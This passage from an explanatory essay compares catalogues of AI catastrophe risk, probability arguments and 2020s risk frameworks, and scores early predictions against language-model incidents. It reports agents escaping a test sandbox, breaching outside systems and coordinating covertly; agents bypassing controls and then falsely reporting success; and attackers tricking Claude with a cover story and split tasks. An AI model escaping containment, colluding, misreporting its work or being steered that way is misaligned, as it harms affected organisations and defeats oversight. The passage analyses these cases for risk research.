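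Soares also showed that someone who is unsure of every step, and gives each an even chance, would put the probability of all n steps at 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5 percent for three steps and about 1.6 percent for six. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it resulted from the number of steps. Given n alternatives, any one of which would be enough, the same person would arrive at 1 − 1/2ⁿ, or 87.5 percent for three and about 98 percent for six. So equally uncertain readers can reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they are given a catalogue of six routes or a chain of six steps.

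Carlsmith had also restated his argument as a set of ways for humanity to avoid the catastrophe, which gave a 95 percent chance of survival. Soares replied that this was the same calculation, inverted. He thought a fair test would compare a list of what must happen for catastrophe with a list of what must happen for survival. In his example, survival requires at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that takes safety seriously. He gives these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which multiply to a 22.5 percent chance of survival.

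Carlsmith answered that people can survive without all three. They might have less than twenty years and still succeed, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. He also thought some arguments really are conjunctive, however one phrases them. His example was the prediction that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He thought that if one underlying cause makes several steps likely, it should become a premise itself. He doubted that the routes he had missed made up as much as half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If he was right, including them would at most double his estimate to 10 percent, still far below 77 percent.

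Much of the remaining disagreement was about how people would respond to a smaller disaster. Soares expected them to fail to act on the warning, as he thought they had after the pandemic, which cost trillions of dollars without ending research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he pointed to the reaction against nuclear power after much smaller accidents. He thought an AI that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough, but thought it unlikely that an AI would be able to do that much harm and no more.

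### Soares's case that ruin is disjunctive

A year later, in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) put the chance of ruin within his readers' lifetimes above 90 percent. He listed more than a dozen things that would have to go right to avoid it. For example, a leading organisation must know of a workable way to use AGI to prevent disaster and have time to carry it out. Safety researchers must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The team that builds the AGI must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones and must not leak the technology.

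Soares listed the ways people could fail to prevent one kind of disaster, a misaligned AGI, whereas Sotala listed ways disaster could happen, including several that do not require an AI to escape. Soares left misuse out of his 90 percent because he expected a society that had cleared all the other hurdles to handle it reasonably well. The variety of routes in the catalogues therefore adds nothing to his figure. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) uses "disjunctive" still more narrowly. It applies the word to the claim that AI could quickly outperform people, because any of several advantages, such as speed, would be enough. Like Yudkowsky's 2008 reasons for a hard takeoff, these are alternatives for a single step.

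Soares expected critics to say that he had committed the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. Suppose that ten things must go right and each has an 80 percent chance. If they are independent, humanity's chance of survival is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, but if they all succeed or fail together, it is 80 percent. He agreed that the items were correlated, mainly because they all depended on humanity's general competence. He also accepted that adding problems to the list could never push the chance of survival below the chance that he was wrong about that competence.

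Invented figures show how little the list matters once this is granted. Let there be a 10 percent chance that people handle AGI competently, in which case everything goes right. Otherwise each of ten things has an independent 50 percent chance. The probability of survival is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 10.1 percent.

With twenty things on the list, the figure is 10.0 percent. The answer depends almost entirely on the judgement about competence, which Soares supported with examples such as the American government's early handling of COVID tests.

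Another reader pointed out that Soares had assumed, without stating it as a premise, that an early misaligned AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had edited the post, answered that human intelligence is a poor guide to what is possible. In Go, only a year passed between the first time a program beat a professional and the last time any professional beat the best program. This shows that machines can pass people quickly in a game with fixed rules. It is weaker evidence about a conflict in which people start with nearly all the resources, and the 90 percent also depends on how that conflict would go.

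### Estimates after 2022

Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10 percent by 2022. The quarrel over method returned after Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and divided the argument into five stages. He gave a 90 percent chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30 percent chance that ordinary training fails to make them safe, a 30 percent chance that better methods also fail, a 40 percent chance that people don't notice and shut the AI down in time, and an 80 percent chance that it can then defeat humanity:

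0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6 percent.

He knew of the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He argued that Trump's early victories had made his later ones likely, but that even if people build misaligned agents, it is far from guaranteed that everyone dies. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that calling each figure conditional doesn't make it conditional. To show the danger of the method, he used it to produce a high chance of extinction. If one gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99 percent sounds reasonable for any one year, the chance of extinction within the century is 63 percent.

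Harms also named routes that the five stages omit. Someone could misuse an obedient superintelligence, a single hostile one could threaten everybody even if most were safe, or people could gradually lose their influence. The reviewer had counted misuse separately, at 8 percent. If the two dangers are independent, the total is about 10 percent, four times the figure for the chain. This is the strongest case for the catalogues' point, because the reviewer doubted the standard story yet thought one route outside it was more likely. But the total rose because he gave misuse 8 percent, and a route he considered negligible would have added almost nothing.

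In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) declined to add up the routes because they overlap and influence one another. For example, competition can weaken safeguards, careless organisations can give AI too much access, and people can misuse autonomous systems. Sienicki and Sienicki applied the same caution to defences, because safeguards that rely on the same infrastructure can fail together, just as one flood could disable both of a reactor's pumps.

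They did offer a way to calculate a total risk without assuming that the routes are independent. Every future either contains a civilisation-wide catastrophe caused by AI or does not, so the two cases cannot overlap. As an invented example, suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is 20 percent, and one in four of these catastrophes ends in extinction or some other permanent loss. Suppose there is also a 3 percent chance that people permanently lose control of their future without one. The total chance of permanent loss is then 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.03 = 8 percent. This counts no future twice, but someone still has to estimate the three numbers.

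### What the lists justified

The catalogues showed that refuting the standard story does not refute the case for AI risk, and that a defence against escape leaves other dangers in place. They did not show that catastrophe was probable. They gave a reason not to dismiss it, because the total probability of catastrophe cannot be lower than the probability of the most likely route.

How far a new entry B should raise an estimate that already covers the routes in A is a matter of simple arithmetic:

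P(A or B) − P(A) = P(B and not A).

A new route adds to the total probability of catastrophe only through futures in which it happens and no route already on the list does. A tenth way for an AI to trick its guards adds little, since an AI able to use it could probably have used one of the other nine. The gradual handover of control adds more because it can happen in futures where nobody ever confines an AI and there is no hard takeoff.

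## How did the risk frameworks of the 2020s reuse the early catalogues?

In the 2020s new groups drew up lists of AI risks, many of them for companies, governments and auditors dealing with systems already in use. Only some of these lists cite the early catalogues. The clearest descendant is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland launched in 2024. They collect entries from other people's lists and sort them by cause and by type of harm. They started from Yampolskiy's matrix for the causes. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Risk Repository* that they chose it because it was simple, comprehensive, often cited and clear enough to use. Yampolskiy had not defined "deployment", so they defined it as the point at which end users, and not only developers, use the product.

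### From four causes to three questions

Slattery and colleagues began by keeping the matrix's timing and splitting its four causes into two variables, one for whether the danger came from inside or outside the AI system and one for intent. "On purpose" became external and intentional, "by mistake" became external and unintentional, and "independently" became internal and unintentional. "Environment" became an external cause with its own kind of intent. After they had added options such as "both" and "unclear", there were 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 possible combinations in place of eight cells. They then tried the scheme on real entries and revised it three times:

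1. Three coders found "cause" too broad, because intent and timing also seemed to be causes. They had mostly been recording who acted, so they replaced "cause" with "actor". They moved "environment" there too, because they had used it only where nobody acted. They also separated vague entries from those about something other than people or AI, such as the aliens in one document.
2. Two coders found that nearly every clearly described risk involved either a person or an AI, and arose either before or after deployment. They cut each variable to two main options and "other".
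3. Four experts and potential users reviewed the result. One objected that an AI tool is no more an actor than a gun is, so "actor" became "entity".

The final version has 27 combinations of entity (human, AI or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before deployment, after it or other). It drops Yampolskiy's environment column, so his signal from space falls under "other", along with every risk whose description doesn't make clear who caused it.

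The changes also made room for harm that an AI causes intentionally, which the first version had missed. Yampolskiy's "independently" column includes such a case, an AI that pretends to be harmless for years and then takes over. In the final version, harm is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, whether a person or an AI pursues it. Of the entries about AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's, 51 percent describe an AI that does harm intentionally in this sense.

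### What the coded database contains

By March 2026 the database held 1,725 risks from 74 documents, up from over 700 risks in 2024, according to MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks*. Slattery and colleagues could classify 1,480 of the 1,725 by cause.

| Variable | Shares |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13%, other 25% |

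The most common combination, at 18 percent, is a person who intentionally does harm after deployment. Yampolskiy had put his example of a hacker who reverses the goal of a cancer-curing AI in this category. His example of a saboteur who corrupts a system before release falls into a combination that accounts for only 2 percent.

These shares show what people write about, but the database has no information on how likely or severe any risk is. Lists that divide risks more finely also affect the shares more because they contribute more entries. The December 2025 update added about 200 entries from only nine frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). One person coded each entry, and nobody has tested whether outsiders would code the entries the same way.

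The move from "cause" to "entity" also affects the figures. If builders train a system on poor data and it treats some groups unfairly, Yampolskiy would blame a mistake by the builders. But the coders followed the wording of each document, and they recorded the AI as the entity in 71 percent of the entries on unfair discrimination. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks attributed to humans through training and risks attributed to AI through technical standards. This would work only if the wording of a risk showed who could prevent it. In the discrimination example, regulators would need to regulate the builders, even if the document attributed the risk to the AI.

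To sort risks by type of harm, the team started from a list of the dangers of language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. Their list had no category for AI that pursues its own goals, the main subject of the early catalogues. Risks involving the safety and failures of AI systems were among the most common that did not fit the list, so the team added a domain for them, which includes AI that pursues its own goals.

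The repository now has seven domains with 24 subdomains. Of its documents, 49 percent mention AI pursuing its own goals, 21 percent mention competition among developers or states, and 7 percent mention risks from many AIs interacting. The last figure is probably too low. The repository had 23 subdomains in December 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), and the team has since added the one for multi-agent risks. All five documents under it come from 2024 or 2025, so the team may not have rechecked older ones.

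The database includes few of the catalogues. It has Yampolskiy's taxonomy and the review by Everitt and colleagues. The team excluded book chapters, which rules out Sotala's 2019 chapter. Turchin and Denkenberger's journal article is also missing, possibly because the team searched for the words "framework", "taxonomy" and "review", while they called their work a classification. Yampolskiy thought deliberate malevolence was the most important problem, yet the team coded his work under "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" rather than weapons and mass harm.

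### Fewer headings

Other researchers regrouped the routes without collecting them. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, reduced them to three: loss of control, a race to develop AI, and the use of AI as a weapon. These match a division of AI risks into accidents, structural risks and misuse, which Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had proposed in 2019. For loss of control, they reconstructed the standard story as a chain of premises:

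- It is possible to build an AI with a decisive advantage over human intelligence.
- People may be unable to control such an AI.
- An AI's intelligence is logically independent of its goals, so a very clever AI could have any goal (the "orthogonality thesis").
- An AI with almost any goal is likely to seek some of the same things, such as more resources, which would put it in conflict with people.

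They concluded only that it is possible to build an AI that threatens humanity's existence, and said the probability was very low. Like Sotala, they described alternatives to one link, the intelligence explosion. People could also lose control if they kept improving the AI themselves, or if they put a narrow AI in charge of something critical, such as military decisions. They cited Eric Drexler and Stuart Russell for these alternatives, not Sotala.

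Vold and Harris also checked whether new entries were really separate from existing ones. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had worried that armed drones might escape their controllers and destroy humanity. Vold and Harris argued that this is misuse if someone has hacked the drones, and loss of control if the drones start to improve themselves and develop hostile goals. A race among developers is likewise dangerous partly because it makes loss of control more likely.

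One of their entries describes a different mechanism. A country with nuclear weapons can deter an attack as long as its enemy cannot find all its missile submarines. If AI made them easy to find, each side might be tempted to strike first in a crisis. This could happen without anyone losing control of an AI system, and even without a working one, since a government might feel the same pressure if it only believed that its enemy had such an AI.

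They thought nearly all these dangers were indirect, in that AI would remove the conditions people need to live rather than kill everyone itself. They doubted that an AI would deliberately wipe out humanity, because malice seemed to require something like consciousness. This is a weak reason, because an AI could kill people to stop them interfering with its plans. Vold and Harris had themselves stressed that the argument about control does not depend on consciousness.

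### Who is accountable?

In *TASRA*, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) sorted risks by who is responsible for them. They cited Yampolskiy's matrix but said it was not exhaustive, because he had assumed that the creators of an AI share one intention. That assumption leaves out the harm that many AI systems with different makers and purposes may do together. They borrowed their method from fault trees, in which the ends of the tree cover all the cases if the branches at every step do. They admitted that covering all the cases does not make a taxonomy useful. For example, sorting risks by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover them all.

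| Type | Who is responsible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Nobody in particular | In 2010 trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off American shares in minutes |
| Bigger than expected | Makers who misjudge the scale | An advice bot spreads to over half of people in their twenties, and groups of friends quit their jobs together |
| Worse than expected | Makers whose well-meant product does harm | An email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous, and people come to distrust one another |
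| Wilful indifference | A company that ignores the harm it does | A company keeps a profitable system that makes users cause problems for one another |
| Criminal weaponisation | Criminals | Someone fits delivery drones with explosives |
| State weaponisation | Governments | Armed drones kill people on a massive scale |

Of the examples, only the crash of 2010 was a real event. None involves a superintelligence, and most would not be catastrophes by Sotala's standard of ten million deaths. For human extinction, Critch and Russell used a longer version of Critch's earlier story about automated companies, which they put under diffusion of responsibility.

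The "wilful indifference" type covers companies that skimp on security to beat a competitor, a case for which Yampolskiy's matrix had no column. But the types overlap. The advice bot, for example, is both more popular and more harmful than its makers expected. Critch and Russell wrote in a footnote that they were unsure whether Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that caused a scandal over hate speech, belonged under "worse than expected" or "criminal weaponisation".

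### Organisations and accumulation

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, divides the risks into malicious use, the AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. It describes their causes as intentional, environmental, accidental and internal. These causes closely resemble Yampolskiy's four columns, although the resemblance does not prove that Hendrycks and colleagues took them from him. The largest difference is in the meaning of "environmental", which for Yampolskiy covered cosmic rays and messages from space, but for Hendrycks and colleagues means the competition that pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe AI or give up control to it.

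Organisational risks are the newest of the four. A laboratory with a poor safety culture can have a disaster even without malicious staff or a close rival, as NASA did with the space shuttle *Challenger*. The early catalogues mentioned careless staff and coding errors, but mostly as features of a single project. Hendrycks and colleagues focused more on how an organisation handles warnings and checks its own work, which managers can change long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

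In 2024 the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed another division, between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure infrastructure and economic disruption, until society is so weak that a shock makes it collapse. Sotala had made a similar point about "global turbulence", and *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a related process in which humans slowly lose influence.

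Accumulative risk is hard to fit into a catalogue, because no single harm would be enough to cause the catastrophe. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a severe shock, such as a war. A healthy society would then have a 1 percent chance of permanent collapse, and a society that AI has weakened would have a 10 percent chance. These figures are invented. The total risk rises from

0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5 percent to 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 percent.

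AI would be responsible for nine-tenths of the risk in the weakened society, even though nothing any AI system had done would count as a route to catastrophe by itself. Showing that the smaller harms add up is difficult, because societies recover from many of them.

### The official lists

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. Its systemic risks are effects on jobs and on human autonomy, and the autonomy heading comes closest to covering the gradual handover of control. Slattery and colleagues did not record loss of human agency among the risks in the 2025 edition.

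The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must assess if they sign it: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

The table shows where each early route appears in six frameworks. "Cited" means the framework cites an early writer on that danger. "Similar" means it covers much the same danger, but the idea may have come from elsewhere. "Absent" means it has no heading that clearly covers the danger. The table leaves out Kasirzadeh's two types because they describe how quickly a catastrophe develops, and many of the routes could take either form.

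| Early route | Vold and Harris | Critch and Russell | Slattery and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | International report, 2026 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile AI takes control | Control problem: cited | Worse than expected: cited | AI pursuing its own goals: cited | Rogue AIs: similar | Malfunctions: similar | Loss of control: similar |
| Developers race | AI race: cited | Diffusion of responsibility: similar | Competitive dynamics: similar | AI race: similar | Absent | Absent |
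| People misuse AI | Weaponisation: cited | Criminal and state weaponisation: similar | Malicious actors: cited | Malicious use: similar | Malicious use: similar | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation: similar |
| People gradually hand over control | Absent | Diffusion of responsibility: similar | Loss of human agency: similar | AI race: similar | Systemic risks: similar | Absent |
| AIs compete or fight | Absent | Diffusion of responsibility: similar | Multi-agent risks: similar | AI race: similar | Absent | Absent |
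| Astronomical suffering | Only in a definition: cited | Absent | AI welfare, in part: similar | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Signals from space, cosmic rays | Absent | Absent | "Other": cited | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| An uploaded mind takes over | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| An AI that runs the world breaks down | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

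The documented influence is narrow. Vold and Harris cite Bostrom, the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the 2018 report on malicious use, and Sotala and Gloor's definition of suffering risks. Critch and Russell cite Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. Neither cites Turchin and Denkenberger, Barrett and Baum's fault tree, or Sotala's chapter, although that chapter makes the fullest case that there are many routes to catastrophe.

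### Why the entries changed

The new entries concern things people can already observe. Of the documents in the MIT database, 63 percent mention unfair discrimination and 56 percent mention breaches of privacy, neither of which was a route to catastrophe in the early lists. Concentration of power, which appears in 41 percent, is a milder form of an older idea. In 2002 Bostrom described a small group ruling the world through the first superintelligence, and the newer lists also cover a few companies gaining most of the money and influence from AI.

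The early writers mainly addressed one another and other researchers. Slattery and colleagues want companies to use their 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, and auditors to organise inspections around the seven domains. In April 2026 the team worked with CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, to sort over 1,000 governance documents by the risks they cover and by other features, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). An auditor can't inspect a company for some of the early entries, such as messages from aliens or the collapse of an AI that runs the galaxy. Companies, auditors and policymakers need entries that they can test for, or that a law can make someone responsible for.

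The technology changed too. Of the 74 documents in the database, 13 are about large language models, 10 are about generative AI, and only 4 are about AGI. Uploading probably disappeared because progress came from training on text rather than copying brains. Neither change fully explains the neglect of suffering, which most early catalogues also left out.

Writing for this new audience left some risks out, most clearly in the EU code. A company can look for all four of the code's named risks in its own model, for example by testing whether the model helps people make a pathogen. But it cannot test a model for its effect on a rival's schedule, or for the point at which a whole economy can no longer take back the decisions it has delegated. The code does not name racing, the gradual handover or conflict among AIs, which all depend on many companies and systems at once.

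## What did the catalogues foresee about language models, and what did they miss?

The frameworks of the 2020s kept the early entries that companies and auditors could use, but that doesn't show whether the early writers were right about the technology. None of the early catalogues was written about the kind of AI system that was leading by 2026, the large language model, which learns mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. Many of these models worked as "agents", carrying out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser.

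Some of their passages look remarkably accurate, but a long list will score some hits by luck. If each of 26 entries has a 10 percent chance of matching something that later happens, and the entries are independent, the chance of at least one match is

1 − 0.9²⁶ ≈ 94 percent.

A fair test therefore has to score whole lists, including the entries that nobody quotes. The two lists short enough for this are the eight cells of Yampolskiy's matrix and the eighteen entries in Sotala's summary table for how an AI gains capability and autonomy. Sotala's other entries are hard to score. For example, he listed both "single" and "multiple" for the number of AIs, so one of them has to be right.

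Each entry gets one of four verdicts:

- **Seen in deployed systems**: it has happened with an AI that customers were using.
- **Seen only in tests**: it has happened while people were testing an AI, even if the harm reached outsiders.
- **Not seen**: there is no well-documented public case.
- **Cannot be judged**: the evidence is missing or could not settle the question.

The verdicts are about mechanisms, because none of the events below came anywhere near ten million deaths, Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe.

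### The striking passages

In 2018 Turchin and Denkenberger described a computer virus that uses narrow AI to read a person's email and write a message in the style of the conversation, such as a note about a new version of an article. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* argues that a program could do this without fully understanding language, and that it might also be superhuman at finding weaknesses in software. Both ideas were sound, but Turchin and Denkenberger imagined a virus that spread by itself. In the best-documented early case of large-scale AI hacking, people instead rented a general-purpose commercial product.

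In September 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected a group using Claude to attack about thirty companies and government agencies, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic believed, with high confidence, that the group was working for the Chinese state. The attacks succeeded in a small number of cases. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude did the remaining 80 to 90 percent of the work, including finding weaknesses, writing the code to exploit them, and stealing and sorting data. These figures are Anthropic's own estimates.

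Yampolskiy had described two parts of this method in 2015: an off-the-shelf AI that needs only a goal, and a safe AI that people lie to so that it causes harm. The attackers supplied the goal, told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm testing a client's defences, and split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent. This is the best hit in the matrix, because a developer who took the warning seriously would have known what to test for. Other cases of misuse followed. Malpedia, a database of malicious software, links 37 separate actor labels to a report on misuse that Anthropic published in September 2026.

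Yampolskiy worried about buyers with bad goals, but the phrase "just add goals" also fits agents whose owners give them harmless ones. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber says that an agent with a goal, tools and some access will sometimes delete data or bypass a control to finish its task, and in some cases will then report that everything went well.

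His warning about a flipped sign also came true, four years later, though through an accident rather than the hacker he had imagined. In 2019 OpenAI was training GPT-2, an early language model, on people's preferences. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) describe the method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. People chose the best of four samples of text, a second model learned to predict their choices, and GPT-2 learned to write text that the second model rated highly. A change to the code reversed the sign of the rating, so GPT-2 learned to write what people liked least.

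This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of a second term, a penalty for straying too far from ordinary language, so the text stayed fluent. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a training run, as Toyota lets its workers stop the assembly line.

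The bug was a laboratory accident, so it belongs in Yampolskiy's cell for mistakes before deployment, not the one where he put his example. It is closer to Tomasik's near miss, because the model could write such bad text only after learning what people disliked. The bug is good evidence that such a reversal can happen, but we can infer little about how a powerful AI would behave from a text generator that offends its readers.

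Yampolskiy's remark about bad data was hardly a prediction, since IBM's Watson, which he cited, had already picked up swearing from its training material. He warned that an AI could grow up like "a human raised by wolves". The GPT-2 work contains a subtler case, in which the model learned the wrong behaviour from human raters without being given offensive material. Ziegler and colleagues also trained the model to summarise articles, and it learned to copy whole sentences. The raters preferred its copied summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 percent of the time for news stories. The researchers disagreed with the raters and suspected that the raters had looked for copied sentences because that was quick to check.

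### The agents that left their tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed a security incident during a test of its models, in which agents were taking a hacking exam called ExploitGym. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in their isolated test environment, escaped through it, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), they were looking for the answers to the exam. Fortune reported in August that the agents had used a secret message board to coordinate the attack. They had access to Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July.

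Other developers then looked for similar cases. Anthropic found three in more than 141,000 test runs, or about one in every 47,000, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic admitted that in each case its models had gained access to an outside organisation's real systems. The cause was more ordinary than at OpenAI. Someone had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake, as Tolomia (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Claude AI models breached three real companies during cybersecurity tests*. In August, British researchers reported 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents, which Abdullahi (2026) describes in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. Their tests were permissive, so this number does not show how often agents would act this way in ordinary use.

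The July attack matches several entries in the catalogues. Sotala had listed escape through a technical weakness. Yampolskiy had warned that AIs could be dangerous as a group even if each was safe alone, although nobody has shown that these agents would have been safe alone. He had also warned that an AI might seize computing power to help with its task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell claimed in November that the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computers, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

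The motive does not match the treacherous turn, because these agents were pursuing the task that people had given them. A Hugging Face employee who studied the attack thought the agent was not trying to break anything. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour emerged in its research environment in May, and that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security. The incident therefore supports the claim that an AI with a harmless goal may break rules to reach it, but it is not evidence that an AI would behave well for years while waiting to take over.

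The attack also makes the 2026 International AI Safety Report look dated, because the report judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. A United Nations panel later defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI. OpenAI's agents met part of that definition for several days in July.

### Who wanted confinement?

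Sotala questioned the assumption that developers would want to confine an AI. Of the reasons he gave for releasing one, profit turned out to matter most. But even his account usually starts with a confined AI that somebody decides to release.

There was rarely such a moment with language models, because companies sold them as products and connected them to the internet so customers could have them search the web and use other software. Anthropic listed access to such tools as one of three developments that made the espionage campaign possible. Developers did confine models for tests, and the July attack began in one of those environments. Turchin and Denkenberger had thought there was "not much risk" from an AI before it left its initial confinement. They would count the attack as happening after the escape, but the agents were already breaking the rules inside the test environment.

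Banks, by contrast, restricted their agents only after putting them to use. All the major American banks use agents in areas such as payments and wealth management, according to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). After the July attack, several large and mid-sized banks separated their agents from critical systems, limited how long the agents could work, and blocked their access to passwords. Some prepared to work without an agent if they had to shut it down. No bank had yet suffered an incident of this kind. Their response is some evidence against the gradual handover, because the banks could still take access back.

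### The score

Three of Sotala's entries have to be judged by measurement. For social manipulation, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI systems were more persuasive than expert human debaters in an experiment. Outside experiments, people have used AI for manipulation, but not yet widely. For biological warfare, a randomised trial reported in 2026 found that AI gave novices no significant advantage in laboratory work, but it used models from mid-2025. For the intelligence explosion, Anthropic says Claude writes most of the code the company adds to its own software. This is part of what a self-improving machine would do, but people still direct the work.

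| Yampolskiy's cell | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a. On purpose, before deployment | Cannot be judged | The makers of a malicious AI would hide it |
| b. On purpose, after deployment | Seen in deployed systems | Attackers lied to Claude and used it for espionage |
| c. By mistake, before deployment | Seen only in tests | Training produced agents that broke out of a test |
| d. By mistake, after deployment | Seen in deployed systems | Agents delete data or bypass controls to finish a task |
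| e. Environment, before deployment | Not seen | Nobody has received an AI from space |
| f. Environment, after deployment | Not seen | A language model has no single bit that keeps it friendly |
| g. Independently, before deployment | Not seen | No AI has rewritten itself and taken up goals of its own |
| h. Independently, after deployment | Cannot be judged | An AI that was pretending would look like a safe one |

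Language models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, an ability an AI would need to pass every test and then turn on people. But neither having this ability nor passing the tests shows whether a model has such a plan.

| Verdict | Sotala's sources of capability | Sotala's ways to autonomy | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in deployed systems | Cyberwarfare; social manipulation | Release for economic reasons; release because the AI seems too weak to be dangerous; release because its values seem safe | 5 |
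| Seen only in tests | None | Escape through a technical weakness | 1 |
| Not seen | Hardware overhang; speed explosion; intelligence explosion; collective takeoff | Escape by manipulating people; release for criminal, ethical or desperate reasons; confined but in control | 9 |
| Cannot be judged | Biological warfare; gradual shift of power; something else | None | 3 |

Together the two lists have 26 entries. Seven have happened in deployed systems, two only in tests and twelve not at all, and five cannot be judged. Some of these verdicts are debatable. The two entries about people releasing an AI because they are confident in its safety count as having happened, since companies test their models and train them to refuse harmful requests before selling them. A stricter judge might say the companies released them for money, which would cut the seven to five.

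Public reports also make it hard to assign an incident to the right cell. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, counted 59 publicly reported cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents caused harm that their operators had not intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12 percent identified the exact model and version. In most cases, outsiders could not confidently tell whether the fault lay in the training, the instructions or the surrounding software, and so could not tell whether the mistake came before or after deployment.

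Most of the entries that have come true concern what people do with AI, such as selling it, trusting it, using it to attack others or making mistakes in building it. None of the four kinds of takeoff has happened, and neither has any entry in which an AI remakes itself. This does not refute those entries, because they concern more advanced AI, which most of the writers did not expect soon. Turchin and Denkenberger relied on a 2017 survey that gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2061, although about one researcher in ten had expected it as early as 2023.

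### What the lists left out

The largest omission is the way general ability arrived. The catalogues expected it to come from a program that improves itself, a copy of a brain or some new design. They did not foresee that a system trained to predict human writing could learn to translate, write programs and give advice. Evidence for this came only at the end of the period, when Ziegler and colleagues noted in 2019 that models trained only to predict text did reasonably well at other language tasks without further training. The closest idea in the catalogues is "prosaic AI", Christiano's term for powerful AI built from existing methods, mainly neural networks, which Turchin and Denkenberger covered in one paragraph.

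Many early stories depend on a machine that misunderstands people. Yampolskiy's AI mishears a command, and Yudkowsky's mistakes smiles for happiness. But a model trained on human writing usually understands what a request means. The agents in July may well have known that people would object to the break-in, but they went ahead anyway.

The catalogues' second omission was the release of AI to the public. They described laboratories, armies and companies that each had an AI, but by 2026 hundreds of millions of people were using the same few models. An attacker no longer needs to build an AI, steal one or persuade a guard to free it, because an ordinary account may be enough. But the developer can watch for misuse and close the account, as Anthropic did in 2025.

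Open weights remove that safeguard, because a model that is already on thousands of private computers does not have to escape. Pistono and Yampolskiy worried about open code, but no catalogue has an entry for open-weight models.

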